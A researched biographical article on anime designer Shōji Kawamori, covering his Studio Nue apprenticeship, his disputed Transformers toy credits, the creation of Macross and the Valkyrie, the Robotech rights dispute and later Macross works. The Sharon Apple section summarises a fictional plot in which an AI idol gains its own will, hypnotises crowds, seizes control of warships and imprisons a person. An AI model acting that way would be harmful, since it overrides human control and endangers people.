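# Shōji Kawamori: from Studio Nue mechanical designer to Macross creator

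## How did a Keio engineering student become a mechanical designer?

Shōji Kawamori (born 1960) is a Japanese mechanical designer, writer and animation director. He is best known for co-creating *The Super Dimension Fortress Macross*, a 1982 television series about a war in space and the civilians living aboard a giant warship, and for designing its VF-1 Valkyrie, a fighter plane that turns into a robot. When he worked on the series, he was an engineering student at Keio University and had already spent several years drawing machines for other people's cartoons and toys, mostly without credit.

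In anime, "mecha" means fictional machines, especially giant robots with a human pilot inside. A mechanical designer draws the machines, and someone else draws the characters. The designer's drawings then go to the production studio, where an animator redraws them as clean model sheets for the other animators to copy. Kazutaka Miyatake, who became Kawamori's mentor, said in an interview collected in Gundam Unofficial's *Sunrise Robot Anime in Great Mechanics* that corners he had drawn straight could come back rounded, and that he once turned a spaceship's tailfins upward because fins pointing outward were hard to animate. An article about the *Gundam* designer Kunio Okawara on the website Scrmbl describes toy companies that want a certain kind of toy and bring enough money to keep a studio going for another year, so a designer also has to think about the plastic toy while drawing for the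 screen.

### Studio Nue

Kawamori learned the trade at Studio Nue, a Tokyo group that planned and designed science fiction for other companies. Four science-fiction fans, Miyatake, Haruka Takachiho, Kenichi Matsuzaki and Naoyuki Kato, set it up around 1972 under the name Crystal Art Studio. Three of them were finishing their studies and needed work. Takachiho, who was 20 and still at university, became president because the company had been his idea. One of their first jobs was *0-Tester*, an animated series from the company later called Sunrise, which wanted them to tidy up machine designs bought from Britain. No drawings arrived, so they designed the machines themselves.

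They became Studio Nue in 1974, in the middle of their work on *Space Battleship Yamato*, a series in which a Second World War battleship flies again as a spaceship. Kawamori himself, in an interview with Kotaku Australia, called Nue the studio that made *Yamato*, which is too generous. The series director, Noboru Ishiguro, remembered Nue as a mecha design company that had got in touch with the production; his comment comes from a 1981 magazine booklet translated in Zimmerit's *Mecha Before Macross*. Still, Nue's share was large. Miyatake designed the ship itself, working from rough drafts by the manga artist Leiji Matsumoto, according to Our Star Blazers' *Figure King design interview 2*. Nue also had opinions about the plan. Miyatake told Adachi (2017), in *Kazutaka Miyatake interview, January 2017*, that the early version he saw had a different battleship, the *Nagato*, as its model, and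 that he and his colleagues wanted a change of focus. (Takachiho remembers the working name as "Mikasa", a third battleship.)

Studio Nue deliberately mixed planning and drawing. Takachiho said he wrote "setting", the background and rules of a fictional world, partly to win the design work that followed from it. The studio was a useful place for the teenage Kawamori, who wanted to invent stories as well as robots.

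### The visit, the job and the degree

Kawamori comes from Toyama Prefecture, on the Sea of Japan coast. Some reference works say he was born in Toyama City, but his own profile doesn't mention the city, so the prefecture is the safer answer. According to his official website, he moved at the age of three from the snowy village of Gokayama to Yokohama, where the streetcars and steam locomotives gave him a severe culture shock. Macross Compendium's *Shoji Kawamori* gives his birthday as 2 February 1960, while other reference works give 20 February. The later date has wider support, and the earlier one may be missing a zero.

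As a boy, Kawamori built things out of paper and blocks and loved the vehicles in the British puppet series *Thunderbirds*. *Yamato* began airing in 1974, during his last year of junior high school. A classmate, Masaharu Ogawa, tracked down two studios that had worked on it, and in the break before high school Kawamori and a group of friends visited Studio Nue. He told Osmond (2019), in *Shoji Kawamori*, that the place was small, old and cluttered, and that the contrast with the series shocked him. He was a little disappointed, but he also came away thinking he might be able to do something in anime himself.

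He stayed in touch and showed the studio his designs. He told Kotaku Australia that he worked there part-time in his last year of high school and full-time from the age of 19, which puts the part-time work around 1977 and the start of the full-time job in 1979 or early 1980. According to his website, he joined Nue while already at Keio, which may refer to the full-time job.

Takachiho recalled that others in the studio kept saying it was too soon to use Kawamori, and that he answered, "Kawamori is already better than you were when you debuted." The 1981 booklet is less flattering. According to it, Nue's staff handed him a manga job called *Black Lion* halfway through and found his lines "very unpolished", and his armour design went unused. The booklet, which is full of jokes, also says that his desk had vanished under a stack of paper and that he was working at Kato's.

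Haruhiko Mikimoto and Hiroshi Ōnogi, friends of Kawamori's from these years, later worked on *Macross*, Mikimoto as character designer and Ōnogi as a scriptwriter. Kawamori told the anime site Full Frontal that he met Mikimoto in the second year of high school. His own memory is better evidence than the usual story that all three became friends at Keio University. Ōnogi attended Keio in the same years. The three were fans of *Mobile Suit Gundam*, Yoshiyuki Tomino's 1979 robot series, and founded a fan club called Gunsight One, in which they held membership numbers one to three.

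Zimmerit places Kawamori's work on the club's *Gundam* fanzine before he joined Nue, but *Gundam* first aired in April 1979, at least a year after he had begun working there part-time. The fanzine could have preceded only his full-time job. It seems likelier that he was a fan and a junior professional at the same time. By 1981 the two roles had more or less merged, with he, Miyatake and Matsuzaki supplying artwork and supervision for *Gundam Century*, an art book from the magazine *OUT*.

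Kawamori was studying engineering at Keio, and his parents strongly opposed a career in anime. His father told him he could do as he liked provided he graduated. According to Kotaku Australia he never did, but this is the reporter's statement, not a quotation. The website's profile mentions his enrolment and engineering studies but no degree, though it is detailed enough to include an acting role. He probably left without a degree, but the only direct statement comes from a single interview. His workload makes it believable. During *Macross* he slept three to three and a half hours a night, and on the train he used the window as a light table for his drawings.

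### Jobs without a credit

The earliest series on Kawamori's website is the 1978 robot show *Tōshō Daimos*. His role is listed as "Guest Mecha Design", which usually means designing machines for particular episodes. He told Full Frontal that he was not credited at the time. Macross Compendium also lists uncredited guest designs for the space-pirate series *Captain Harlock*. *Gordian Warrior* and *The Ultraman* followed, and Takachiho recalled that *The Ultraman* "didn't go so well".

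The website lists Kawamori as guest mecha designer on *Gold Lightan* (1981), but when he told Osmond about his uncredited student work, he described that job as animation. He may have done both. He also mentioned mecha design for *Techno Police 21C* and an unmade project with Tomino called *Asteroid One*.

*Ulysses 31*, a French-Japanese retelling of the *Odyssey* in space, is better documented. The Japanese studio TMS hired Nue, and artists in both countries submitted designs. Kawamori was mainly responsible for the spacecraft, including the hero's ship, the *Odyssey*. A toy company was also involved, and he found it hard to balance everyone's ideas. He remembered that the designers were told to avoid parts that were too sharp because the audience was children. He had never had such an order for the Japanese market.

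Kawamori counts his mecha design for *Crusher Joe* among his student jobs, although the film, based on Takachiho's novels, came out in 1983. He met the animator Ichirō Itano while working on it. They talked about fireworks and agreed that *Star Wars* felt too slow.

Little of this work carried Kawamori's name. He told Osmond that a senior colleague had said Nue could not credit him on everything because he had done too many different kinds of work. Nue also often sold its services as a group, which probably contributed. On Sunrise's *Zambot 3*, for example, the credit was "design cooperation" by Studio Nue. A student who drew a few machines for such a contract could easily go uncredited.

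The pen name Eiji Kurokawa is connected to the same problem. On the first *Macross* series, Kawamori had a design credit under his own name and a supervisor credit under the pen name. He told Full Frontal that even then people thought of him as supervising only the setting, and he called it a hard time. He did not explain the second name, but the senior colleague's objection suggests it was meant to keep a single student from appearing all over the credits. The name's written characters include those for "black" and "shadow", which may be a private joke.

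This makes his early filmography hard to check. Lists compiled later include jobs with no on-screen credit, so much of the evidence is his own memory, sometimes supported by a colleague's.

### Diaclone, Transformers and Optimus Prime

The biggest claims in publicity about Kawamori concern his toy work, and two of them are wrong. Anime Expo's *Shoji Kawamori* (2016), a convention profile, credits him with "designing Takara's original, first-generation Transformers toys", and other biographies say he created Diaclone, the Japanese line from which many of those toys came.

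The toy company Takara launched Diaclone in 1980 as a range of 1:60-scale science-fiction vehicles and robots with tiny pilot figures. Kojin Ono (also spelled Ohno or Oono), who joined Takara that year, said in an interview translated by Barlow (2024), in *Interviews*, that Diaclone belonged to one of two rival teams in the boys' toy department. One of his first tasks was to update the pilot figures, which took him to Studio Nue. There he found Kawamori, who was still a student, and often felt "like an editor waiting for Kawamori-san's manuscripts".

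Nue seems to have been Kawamori's employer while he worked for Takara. According to Kawamori's website, he was "transferred" to Takara shortly after joining Nue, but the word may just be a loose translation. Ono describes him as an outside designer whom Takara's staff visited at his own studio, which agrees with what Kawamori told Kotaku Australia about his full-time job at Nue.

The toys that later became famous were mostly Car Robots, a branch of Diaclone in which a realistic car turns into a robot. Takara's first idea was a science-fiction vehicle, but Ono chose real cars because he thought children would relate to them more easily. The first one he developed was a Lamborghini Countach. Someone had already made a wooden block model of it when he took over; more than one person could therefore work on a toy before it went on sale.

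Takara then tried to sell the line in America. In an interview excerpted in El Duque's *Translated Hideaki Yoke and Koujin Oono Interview* (2012), Hideaki Yoke, another of the line's designers, said the company got a good response when it showed Car Robots at the New York Toy Fair, but could not afford American advertising or the stories needed to sell the characters, so it decided to find a partner. According to TFWiki, a fan encyclopaedia, representatives of the American company Hasbro discovered the toys at the Tokyo Toy Show in 1983. Yoke remembered only that the partnership began by chance. Hasbro also wanted toys from Takara's other line, Microman, whose objects were life-size, and combined the two lines under the name Transformers in 1984. Ono was shocked, and the whole team complained.

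In Diaclone, the robots were machines with drivers. For Hasbro's version, the American writer Bob Budiansky gave them personalities and an origin story, in a week by his own account, and they became characters in their own right. Kawamori thinks this helped in America. He told Kotaku Australia that he had heard a good explanation for why robot anime had struggled there: viewers could not tell whether to root for the pilot or the machine, whereas a Transformer had only one identity. Whatever Kawamori drew for Takara, then, was Battle Convoy, a lorry that turned into a robot and had not yet become the character Optimus Prime.

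Anime News Network's *Shōji KAWAMORI* credits him with Battle Convoy, the toy that became Optimus Prime, and with two Car Robots, a Datsun Fairlady Z and a Nissan Cherry Vanette, which became Prowl and Ironhide among others. The American patents, as tabulated by the collectors' site Transformerland, list Ono as the designer of both cars and Hiroyuki Obara, also of Takara, as the designer of Optimus Prime. For 1984, the table lists 28 toys by five designers. Ono is credited with 17 of the toys, and Kawamori is not one of the five.

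Transformerland warns that a patent is not a full list of contributors. Obara's *Reconfigurable toy assembly* (1985) mostly covers how the toy works, describing a lorry whose tractor unit folds into a humanoid robot and whose trailer opens into a play space for it. An outside artist could have sketched the robot's look without appearing in such a document. On his website, Kawamori claims a similarly limited role, saying he participated in the initial design of Optimus Prime. TFWiki's *Hiroyuki Obara* likewise credits Battle Convoy to Obara "with Shōji Kawamori" and says Obara finalised it. The US patent office mentioned only Obara when it celebrated the patent in a post reproduced in BWTF's *Toys* (2025).

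Most likely, Kawamori contributed early design work to Battle Convoy and Obara turned it into a working toy. Kawamori's claim to the two cars is weaker. Ono holds the patents, and the profile printed with Ono's interview lists Prowl and Ironhide among Ono's creations. Ono mentions Kawamori only in connection with earlier Diaclone work. Kawamori took to building prototypes because in a drawing, he told Full Frontal, "you can cheat the transformation".

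## What did Kawamori contribute to the first Macross series, and how does the Valkyrie work?

*The Super Dimension Fortress Macross* begins in 1999, when an alien warship crashes on a Pacific island. Humans spend ten years rebuilding it as the *Macross*. On the day of its launch, the Zentradi, a race of giants created for war, arrive near Earth, and the ship's old systems fire on them automatically. The crew tries to escape to the Moon but accidentally takes the ship and the town around it to the edge of the solar system. The townspeople live on board while the ship fights its way home. Hikaru, a young pilot, is torn between Minmay, who becomes a pop star, and Misa, an officer on the bridge.

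### From one night's planning to 36 episodes

*Macross* grew out of a project that Kawamori could not sell. In a Forbes interview, *Shoji Kawamori the creator Hollywood copies but never credits* (2015), he described *Genocidas*, a planned science-fiction series. He and Miyatake competed to design a machine for it that did not look human. After more than a year without a good idea, Kawamori went skiing, noticed how his knees had to bend, and drew a walker with knees that bent backwards like a bird's. Miyatake had also thought of backward knees, but his machine had four legs and would have been harder to animate. The client turned down Kawamori's walker because a toy without a human shape would not sell.

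Kawamori, Miyatake, Matsuzaki and a colleague named Morita then made up a new story overnight. They wanted nothing that resembled *Gundam*, *Yamato* or *Star Wars*, and settled on a giant battleship that turns into a giant robot. Kawamori worried that someone else might think of that too, so he put a town inside it, an idea left over from *Ulysses 31*. The ship needed aircraft to protect it. When the group discussed why those aircraft should also take human shape, Matsuzaki suggested giant enemies. This is Kawamori's account, given more than thirty years later, but to his credit he attributes the idea the plot depends on to Matsuzaki.

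The first backer, a company called Wiz, wanted a comedy, while Nue wanted an epic, and the two got on badly. After Wiz went out of business in 1981, Nue bought the rights and looked for another sponsor until Big West, an advertising agency that hoped to move into animation, took on the project. The series cost more than Big West had expected, so the agency brought in the studio Tatsunoko Production, which helped make the series and received the right to distribute it outside Japan, an arrangement that later caused a lot of trouble.

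Big West's producer, Yoshimasa Ōnishi, was a Shakespeare enthusiast and wanted to call the series *Macbeth*. The director, Noboru Ishiguro, thought this would be a mistake, and the team changed it to "Macross". Ishiguro told the story in a 2000 interview, which is included in Zimmerit's *Could we do another Macross?*

Accounts of the planned length disagree. Wiz was apparently ready to pay for 48 episodes, Ishiguro remembered asking for 39 and getting 26, and other figures range from 23 to 27. The series began on 3 October 1982 on the Mainichi Broadcasting System (MBS) network, and its popularity soon led to a request for more episodes. Ishiguro hated this because he had compressed his story to fit the shorter run and now had to lengthen it again. The great battle comes in episode 27. The last nine episodes, set two years later, are the extension, and Ishiguro wasn't sure they had been a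 good idea.

### Who did what

Ishiguro was the series' chief director and one of its three scriptwriters, according to Macross Compendium's *The Super Dimension Fortress Macross*. By his own account, he was the only person on the crew with a notable credit, for *Yamato*. Some of the veterans objected to working with students like Kawamori and Mikimoto and left, so Ishiguro replaced them with animators who had at most two years' experience. Loo, in *Memories*, describes him as "both their father and headmaster" to this young crew.

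The beginners kept polishing their work until the schedule collapsed. Episode 11 went out unfinished, and MBS threatened to drop the series. Kawamori was so anxious afterwards that he could not bear to talk to anyone and felt physical pain. The team caught up partly by making episodes out of old footage. Kawamori wrote and edited one of these, "Phantasm", in about a week.

He and Ishiguro, the director, also argued about a key scene in the romance, early in the series, when Hikaru and Minmay are trapped deep inside the ship. Ishiguro thought that they would enjoy themselves at first and then lose hope, while Kawamori and his friends told him to "think without boundaries". Renato Rivera Rusca, an animation scholar and friend of Ishiguro's, told Zimmerit that he believes the television version follows Ishiguro's idea.

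According to the credits, Matsuzaki planned the story across the episodes and wrote scripts. Kawamori and Miyatake share the mechanical design credit, which doesn't specify who designed which machine. Miyatake also contributed to the Valkyrie.

Mikimoto designed the characters. He and Kawamori were both students, and they once discussed the series so energetically during a lecture that they had to leave. Kawamori remembered Yokohama's Chinatown and imagined something similar aboard the ship. Mikimoto drew a girl singing in a Chinese restaurant, and she became Minmay. Ishiguro thought Mikimoto's drawings had made Minmay a sensation, and he traced them to the pop idol Seiko Matsuda. Mikimoto belonged to Matsuda's fan club and owned albums of her photographs.

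Kawamori designed the Valkyrie, but much of its reputation as a fighter comes from the way Ichirō Itano animated it in many of the air battles. Fans call his acrobatic style of aerial combat the "Itano Circus". Kawamori introduced him to Ishiguro as the man behind the "amazing motion in *Gundam*". Itano was so absorbed in his craft that he could barely afford to eat and drove trucks to get by. Kawamori told Full Frontal that on *Macross* they tried to do what animators on *Gundam* had been told not to do. As a result, Itano would disappear with drawings that Ishiguro had already approved, polish them and come back at the last minute, until a kidney illness stopped him for a while.

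When Osmond asked Kawamori which main elements of the series were his own ideas, he named the Valkyrie with its add-on equipment, the town and its civilian culture, the war resolved by song, and the story composition "before the scenario". Ishiguro's memories support his claim about the Valkyrie. His claims about the town and the song rest mainly on his own word, because the story concept is credited to Studio Nue, with the cooperation of Ishiguro's studio Artland, rather than to any individual.

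Kawamori's claim to the story composition conflicts with the credits. Macross Wiki credits Matsuzaki with "series composition", and the Compendium lists Matsuzaki as series script supervisor. Perhaps Kawamori drafted an outline and Matsuzaki, his senior, developed it into episodes. Kawamori counts the planning of *Macross* among the student jobs for which he never got proper credit. The supervision credit is also unclear. The wiki lists a "Koji Kurokawa" for "setting supervision", probably a misreading of Kawamori's pen name, but it also lists Kawamori under his own name for "supervision".

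Kawamori helped to plan, design, write and edit the television series, but he did not direct it, although some later biographies say he did. Otakon's guest biography says he "created and directed" the series, and Kawamori's website lists "Director" among his roles for 1982. Campbell (2019), in *Meet the animation genius behind Ghost in the Shell*, called him its co-creator and director, though this could refer to the whole franchise. Yet all three also date his debut as a director to the 1984 film version, which Kawamori, in the Forbes interview, called his first real work as a director.

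### How the Valkyrie changes shape

The Valkyrie changes between its three forms without losing or gaining a part.

In Fighter form, the Valkyrie looks much like the F-14 Tomcat, an American naval jet with two widely spaced engines and wings that sweep back for speed. The pilot sits in the nose. The two long engine housings are the robot's folded legs, and the exhaust nozzles are its feet. The arms lie in the gap between the engines. The head hangs under the body of the plane, where it serves as a laser turret. Pilots use this form for high speed and long distances, in the air or in space.

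To change to GERWALK, the engine housings swing down and forward to become legs with backward-bending knees. The arms unfold from between them to the sides, and a hand grips the plane's gun. The nose, cockpit and wings stay where they were. With its engines pointing towards the ground, the machine can hover, land in a small space or move quickly at low altitude. The name stands for "Ground Effective Reinforcement of Winged Armament with Locomotive Knee-joint", a phrase presumably devised to fit the acronym.

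In Battroid mode, the nose folds down to form the front of the robot's body, with the pilot still inside and a shield over the cockpit glass. The legs straighten, and the knees bend like a person's. The arms move into place at the shoulders, and the turret rises between them to become the head. The wings sweep all the way back behind the robot, where the tail section also folds away. The Battroid is nearly 13 metres tall and can fight the Zentradi hand to hand. During one rescue, the heroes disguise a Valkyrie as a Zentradi officer.

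The transformation therefore has a reason within the story, which Kawamori thinks helped the series abroad. He said that robots of the time were not very believable, but that viewers can follow the logic of a plane that changes shape to fight giants.

### Why he builds models

Kawamori distinguishes "design", the mechanism, from "styling", the appearance. He compares design to composing music and styling to arranging it. He complained that many transforming machines had engines and seats that would no longer work after the change, or needed outside parts added. He wanted the whole transformation to be one self-contained process.

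Kawamori developed the Valkyrie from sketches of transforming suits of armour that he had drawn in high school. In an early version, the arms stretched forward and joined to make the plane's nose, which made the design too fat to pass for an aircraft. Then, while fiddling with a model of an F-14, he noticed the gap between its engines and realised the arms could go there.

In an interview on Macross World, translated by Matt Alt, Kawamori said that he had based the design on the Battroid from the beginning and that it gradually came to resemble the F-14, which he later thought it did too closely. This is compatible with the account above if he had the robot first and then saw from the real plane where to store its arms. The F-15 Eagle was another influence, and the name is a tribute to the XB-70 Valkyrie, an experimental American bomber that he calls "genius".

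The toy company objected that planes did not sell, and drawings did not change its mind. By Kawamori's account, it approved both the design and the series on the spot after seeing a working model. According to Zimmerit, Kawamori paid for the prototype himself. Ishiguro had doubted that anyone could make such a toy at a reasonable price, and said of seeing the model, "we thought we saw a miracle". He recalled that Kawamori was shocked too, and gave much of the credit to the skill of Japanese model makers.

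The model also led Kawamori back to the rejected walker design. He told Forbes that during work on the mock-up it became clear that the plane's legs could bend like the old GERWALK's, which gave the Valkyrie its third form. *Animerica* magazine gave a slightly different account, in which the manufacturer, Takatoku Toys, sent him a prototype whose legs did not yet lock and swung down. The accounts differ on whose prototype it was, but in both he found the middle form through a physical object rather than on paper. His website's phrase "independently developed", used for his work on the Valkyrie at 21, is therefore too strong, because he had the central idea but other people helped make it work.

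Kawamori continued to use models in his design work. He told Full Frontal that he began with paper, moved on to polystyrene and then turned to Lego, because he had to rebuild a polystyrene model from scratch whenever he changed something. Sometimes he sketches first and sometimes he builds first. In a drawing, an arm can shrink unnoticed as it passes an engine, but on a toy it gets stuck. In a video on his website, he uses a Lego prototype to show how the YF-30, a later *Macross* fighter, transforms.

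The website also calls the Valkyrie the "world's first fully variable three-stage fighter". It was certainly not the first transforming robot, since the 1975 series *Brave Reideen* had a giant robot that turned into a bird, with transforming toys to match. The claim could only be true of the combination of a fighter plane, three usable forms and no detachable parts. Kawamori was more cautious, telling Forbes that mecha at the time "rarely" did the whole transformation in one process. Ishiguro likewise remembered toys whose owners had to remove a piece and reattach it elsewhere. The narrower claim is plausible, but the website doesn't compare the Valkyrie with earlier designs to show that it was the first.

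The Valkyrie influenced both toys and later anime. Takatoku's 1:55 scale toy could make the full transformation, and Hasbro later sold a modified version in its Transformers line as Jetfire. *Gundam* adopted a robot that turns into a flying machine for its 1985 series, *Zeta Gundam*.

### Minmay's song and the end of the war

Kawamori said he worked out the ending after production had begun. War stories usually end with the stronger side's weapons winning, and he wanted something else. The Zentradi had no culture of their own and Minmay was a singer, so her songs could shock them. He thought this ending might be a world first.

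The series spends many episodes preparing for the battle with the main Zentradi fleet. Zentradi men and women live apart, and the sight of a kiss bewilders their commanders. Zentradi spies shrunk to human size come aboard the *Macross*, and some like the life there so much that they defect. When the main fleet attacks and kills most of the people on Earth, the *Macross* broadcasts Minmay singing and kissing her boyfriend. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Super Dimensional Fortress Macross*, the broadcast distracts the fleet and the humans destroy it.

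In the television series, the song wins over some of the enemy and paralyses others long enough for a hopelessly outnumbered ship to win. Kawamori contrasts the series with the film, in which weapons finish off the last enemy. But weapons also play a large part in the television victory, so it is slightly too simple to say that song resolves the war.

Ishiguro recalled that everyone on the team pitched in with lyrics for the songs and asked the composer, Kentarō Haneda, for a tune. According to the recording director, Haneda often needed only about an hour, and he wrote to suit the vocal range of Mari Iijima, Minmay's voice actress. Iijima became a celebrity and began a singing career.

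Kawamori told Osmond that some viewers found the series very interesting while others could not accept Minmay singing in the middle of a war, and he agreed that many of the second group were *Gundam* fans. He had been one himself, which was partly why he wanted to make something totally different. Ishiguro remembered many complaints about Minmay from women. Kawamori later said that the backlash was intentional, and Mikimoto explained that Minmay was a smokescreen for Misa, the true heroine. These explanations could be hindsight, though Hikaru does choose Misa in the end.

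The series averaged a 6.4% rating on Sundays at 2 p.m., according to Macross Wiki, but reached 36% on a local station in Yamagata that showed it on Wednesdays at 5:30. The wiki attributes the series' extension to fan support and merchandise sales.

### Robotech

In 1984 the Los Angeles company Harmony Gold licensed *Macross* from Tatsunoko. The series was too short for American syndication, in which local stations buy a programme and often show it every weekday, so Harmony Gold combined it with two other series with separate stories, *Super Dimension Cavalry Southern Cross* and *Genesis Climber Mospeada*. It released the combined series as *Robotech* (1985), with 85 episodes about three successive wars on Earth.

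This took a lot of rewriting. *Southern Cross*, for instance, was originally set on a distant planet. The *Macross* part kept most of its animation but got new dialogue and a changed story. Hikaru became Rick Hunter, the Valkyrie became the Veritech and GERWALK became Guardian. The credits named the staff of the English version and two Tatsunoko producers, but not the original creators.

Kawamori told Forbes that he had not sat through all of *Robotech* and that the combination felt forced. His main objection was that Harmony Gold had changed the story without the original creators' approval. Four years later, he called it a "pirated version" in an interview with Full Frontal. That isn't quite accurate legally, since Harmony Gold had a licence from the company that held the foreign distribution rights, but his objection to the lack of consent is reasonable. In both interviews, he also said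 he was grateful that people around the world had seen the work. At American air shows, pilots occasionally told him they watched *Robotech* and liked the designs.

The dispute became serious in 1999, when Harmony Gold asserted exclusive rights to the series and its merchandise outside Japan and sent warning letters to dealers who imported *Macross* toys. Big West and Studio Nue sued Tatsunoko in Tokyo. In 2002 the court ruled that the plaintiffs owned the original character and mecha designs, and in 2003 it ruled that Tatsunoko owned the production rights to the 1982 series. Most later *Macross* works stayed off the international market.

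Bigwest and Harmony Gold (2021) announced on 9 April 2021 that they had signed a settlement on 1 March. It immediately allowed most of the *Macross* films and television sequels to be released worldwide. In return, Bigwest recognised Harmony Gold's exclusive licence from Tatsunoko to use 41 *Macross* characters and machines in *Robotech* and its merchandise outside Japan. Bigwest also agreed not to oppose the Japanese release of a planned live-action *Robotech* film, and the companies promised to cooperate on distributing future projects.

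The settlement allowed Kawamori's later work to be released abroad but left in place the adaptation he had objected to. Studio Nue had been Big West's partner in the lawsuit, but the announcement names only Big West and Harmony Gold as signatories.

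## What did he do as director and supervisor of the later Macross works?

Kawamori became a director with *Macross: Do You Remember Love?*, the film version of the television series. The series ended in June 1983, and the film opened in Japanese cinemas in July 1984. His website gives his age at the time as 23, which must refer to the production, because he was 24 when the film opened. He shared the director's credit with Noboru Ishiguro, who had run the series and was more than twenty years older. The website doesn't mention Ishiguro, and the joint credit doesn't show who directed which scenes. Despite his age, Kawamori had already learned most of the jobs a director oversees by working on the series.

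### A new version of the same war

The film compresses most of the story up to the great battle of episode 27 into less than two hours. It begins with the *Macross* already deep in space and the town on board. Zentradi men and women merely live apart in the series, but in the film they are at war with each other. Minmay's song is also different. In the last battle, she sings an ordinary love song whose words Misa found among the ruins of an ancient civilisation and translated.

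Kawamori told Osmond that he couldn't bear to stay in one format and had enjoyed being able to change all the designs for the film. He wanted the Zentradi machines to look so unlike the Valkyries that viewers could tell friend from foe at once. He also imagined that an advanced civilisation would grow its ships biologically, as coral grows, which is why the ships look half alive.

Kawamori told Full Frontal that he painted cels for the film himself, an unusual job for a director. Cels were the transparent sheets used in animation at the time. Painters normally coloured them from the back and used an airbrush for special effects, but Kawamori worked from the front, adding small details with paint markers and heavier shadows with another kind of marker. He can't have meant every cel, since a feature film needs tens of thousands of them.

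The film and the series contradict each other, and Kawamori never chose between them. Later *Macross* stories treat the film as a historical drama about the war, made by people in their fictional world. He has said that the real *Macross* is out there somewhere, and that it looks one way when told at the length of a series and another when told at the length of a film.

Kawamori told 平林 (Hirabayashi, 2021), in *河森正治氏インタビュー*, that in his mid-twenties he lost all motivation whenever someone else announced an idea resembling one of his own, because he saw no point in doing what another person could do. It took him a year or two to get over this. He came to think of a work as a hop, a step and a jump, in which the first two could use what already existed and only the jump had to be new. The later *Macross* works fit this description quite well. They keep the transforming planes, the songs and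 usually the love triangle, and each adds something new.

Big West marked the tenth anniversary of Macross in 1992 with the first sequel, *Macross II: Lovers Again*, a six-part OVA (original video animation, made for sale on video). Haruhiko Mikimoto returned to design the characters, but neither Kawamori nor Studio Nue took part. Studio Nue later declared that the story took place in a parallel world.

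### Macross Plus

Kawamori returned with two productions at once, *Macross Plus* and *Macross 7*. When Osmond asked him about a disturbing scene in *Macross Plus*, he said he didn't have to worry about the content because it was for people who had seen the first series and were now ten years older. *Macross 7* was mainly for teenagers. He was 34 when both began to appear in 1994, and he told Hirabayashi that people at Studio Nue used to say, half joking, that ideas ran out at 35.

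*Macross Plus* is an OVA in four episodes of about 40 minutes each, released between August 1994 and June 1995. In 2040, on the colony planet Eden, two test pilots compete to have their prototype chosen as the next Valkyrie. Isamu is reckless, and Guld, who is part Zentradi, is controlled and resentful. They were childhood friends until an incident involving a girl named Myung, who now returns as a music producer. Guld blames Isamu for what happened, but near the end he remembers that he assaulted Myung himself and repressed the memory.

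The contest resembles the US Air Force's Advanced Tactical Fighter programme, in which two prototypes competed, and Guld's aircraft draws heavily on the losing design, the Northrop YF-23. Kawamori, Itano and other staff travelled to Edwards Air Force Base in California and took lessons from a dogfighting school. Kawamori told Hirabayashi that he starts from nature or from practical objects such as aircraft and cars, and avoids using anything already designed for a film or a game.

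Kawamori directed *Macross Plus* with Shinichirō Watanabe, who later made *Cowboy Bebop*. Kawamori was chief director, which his website translates as "Executive Director"; a chief director supervises a work while another director runs the daily production. In 2019 he described to Full Frontal how they worked together. He began alone with the story concept, the basis of the characters and the order of events. Watanabe and the scriptwriter Keiko Nobumoto then joined him, and they developed the script through discussion. The two directors divided the storyboards, the sketches that plan a film shot by shot. Kawamori took the main aerial battles and Watanabe the rest, though they advised each other. Kawamori checked camera angles and layouts but left the details and the direction to Watanabe. Kawamori also handled the editing and the voice recording. They ordered the music together, and Kawamori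 had the final say.

Five years later, he gave a different version at an Anime NYC convention round table, where Comics Beat reported him saying that he had Watanabe handle "the daily life and battle sequences". The earlier account is more convincing on this point because it is more specific and Kawamori's website gives him a storyboard credit for the OVA. Both could be partly true if Kawamori storyboarded the battles and Watanabe saw them through production. In the 2024 account, Kawamori also gave a reason for having two directors. He was busy with *Macross 7* as well, so Watanabe dealt with people at the studio from day to day.

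Kawamori said at the same round table that he gave Nobumoto the main story and overall plot, and that she filled out the characters and was particularly good at dialogue. Yoko Kanno composed the score, and members of the Israel Philharmonic recorded most of the orchestral music in Tel Aviv. Kawamori admired how she fitted her music to each scene. In his account of later productions, he ordered music from her by describing the world and the characters, and she never simply agreed but asked, "okay, and then?" For *Macross Frontier*, she was satisfied once he told her that the story took place at an academy in space and that the main characters might never meet again once they were separated.

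Kawamori designed the new Valkyries for Macross Plus. His old mentor Kazutaka Miyatake designed the cockpit of Guld's plane, the flight suits and the Ghost, an unmanned fighter that makes both prototypes unnecessary. Kōji Morimoto designed the concert scene, one of the most striking in the OVA.

The 1995 film version is more Kawamori's own. He said he managed most of it himself, cutting about two and a half hours of story down to 115 minutes and storyboarding the new scenes. "Maybe we could say I had more influence on the movie," he told Full Frontal. Watanabe still shares the directing credit. The film returned to cinemas in Britain in 2019 and in the United States in 2021.

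### Sharon Apple

In *Macross Plus*, the most famous singer in the galaxy is a virtual idol named Sharon Apple, a computer program that appears on stage as a hologram. The public believes she is a finished artificial intelligence, but Myung secretly supplies her emotions during concerts. Then a scientist on the project installs an illegal chip that gives Sharon a will of her own. She hypnotises an audience on Earth, takes control of the Ghost and the old *Macross*, and holds Myung prisoner. Guld dies destroying the Ghost, and Isamu shoots his way to Sharon's central computer.

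Kawamori mostly talks about Sharon as a pop star. In 2019 he told Osmond that he had often described Sharon and her frantic fans to his staff, who said the idea was crazy and would never happen. "But then Hatsune Miku appeared and I could say I told you so!" Miku, a singing-software character introduced in 2007, has since filled concert halls. Her voice comes from recordings of the actress Saki Fujita, and Kawamori was interested in how having a person "inside" her resembled the relationship between Sharon and Myung. He had felt awkward about Miku at first but thought her makers were improving her. Miku's popularity supports his idea that crowds would adore a singer who was not there. But she doesn't write her own songs or have a will, so the comparison has little to do with the second half of the plot.

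At the 2024 round table, a reporter asked Kawamori whether Sharon had set the precedent for VTubers, online performers who appear as animated characters. According to Anime Corner's *Shoji Kawamori on Macross and More*, he had noticed that VTubers did very similar things to Sharon, but he did not know whether she had influenced them. He said it had all become real much faster than he had expected.

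Another reporter asked Kawamori about "AI media" and the questions he had wanted to raise in *Macross Plus* and his 2018 series *Last Hope*. According to Comics Beat, he answered that he had never thought AI would develop so quickly. In the 1990s he and his colleagues expected it to replace people in simple tasks, but he did not foresee this happening in creative fields. Its development had made him ask what life is and what AI is. He found its answers increasingly human but without emotion, and thought it would take more time to get that far. He was interested in how much data AI, like living beings, needs to progress. He did not say whether he supported or opposed using generative AI to make anime.

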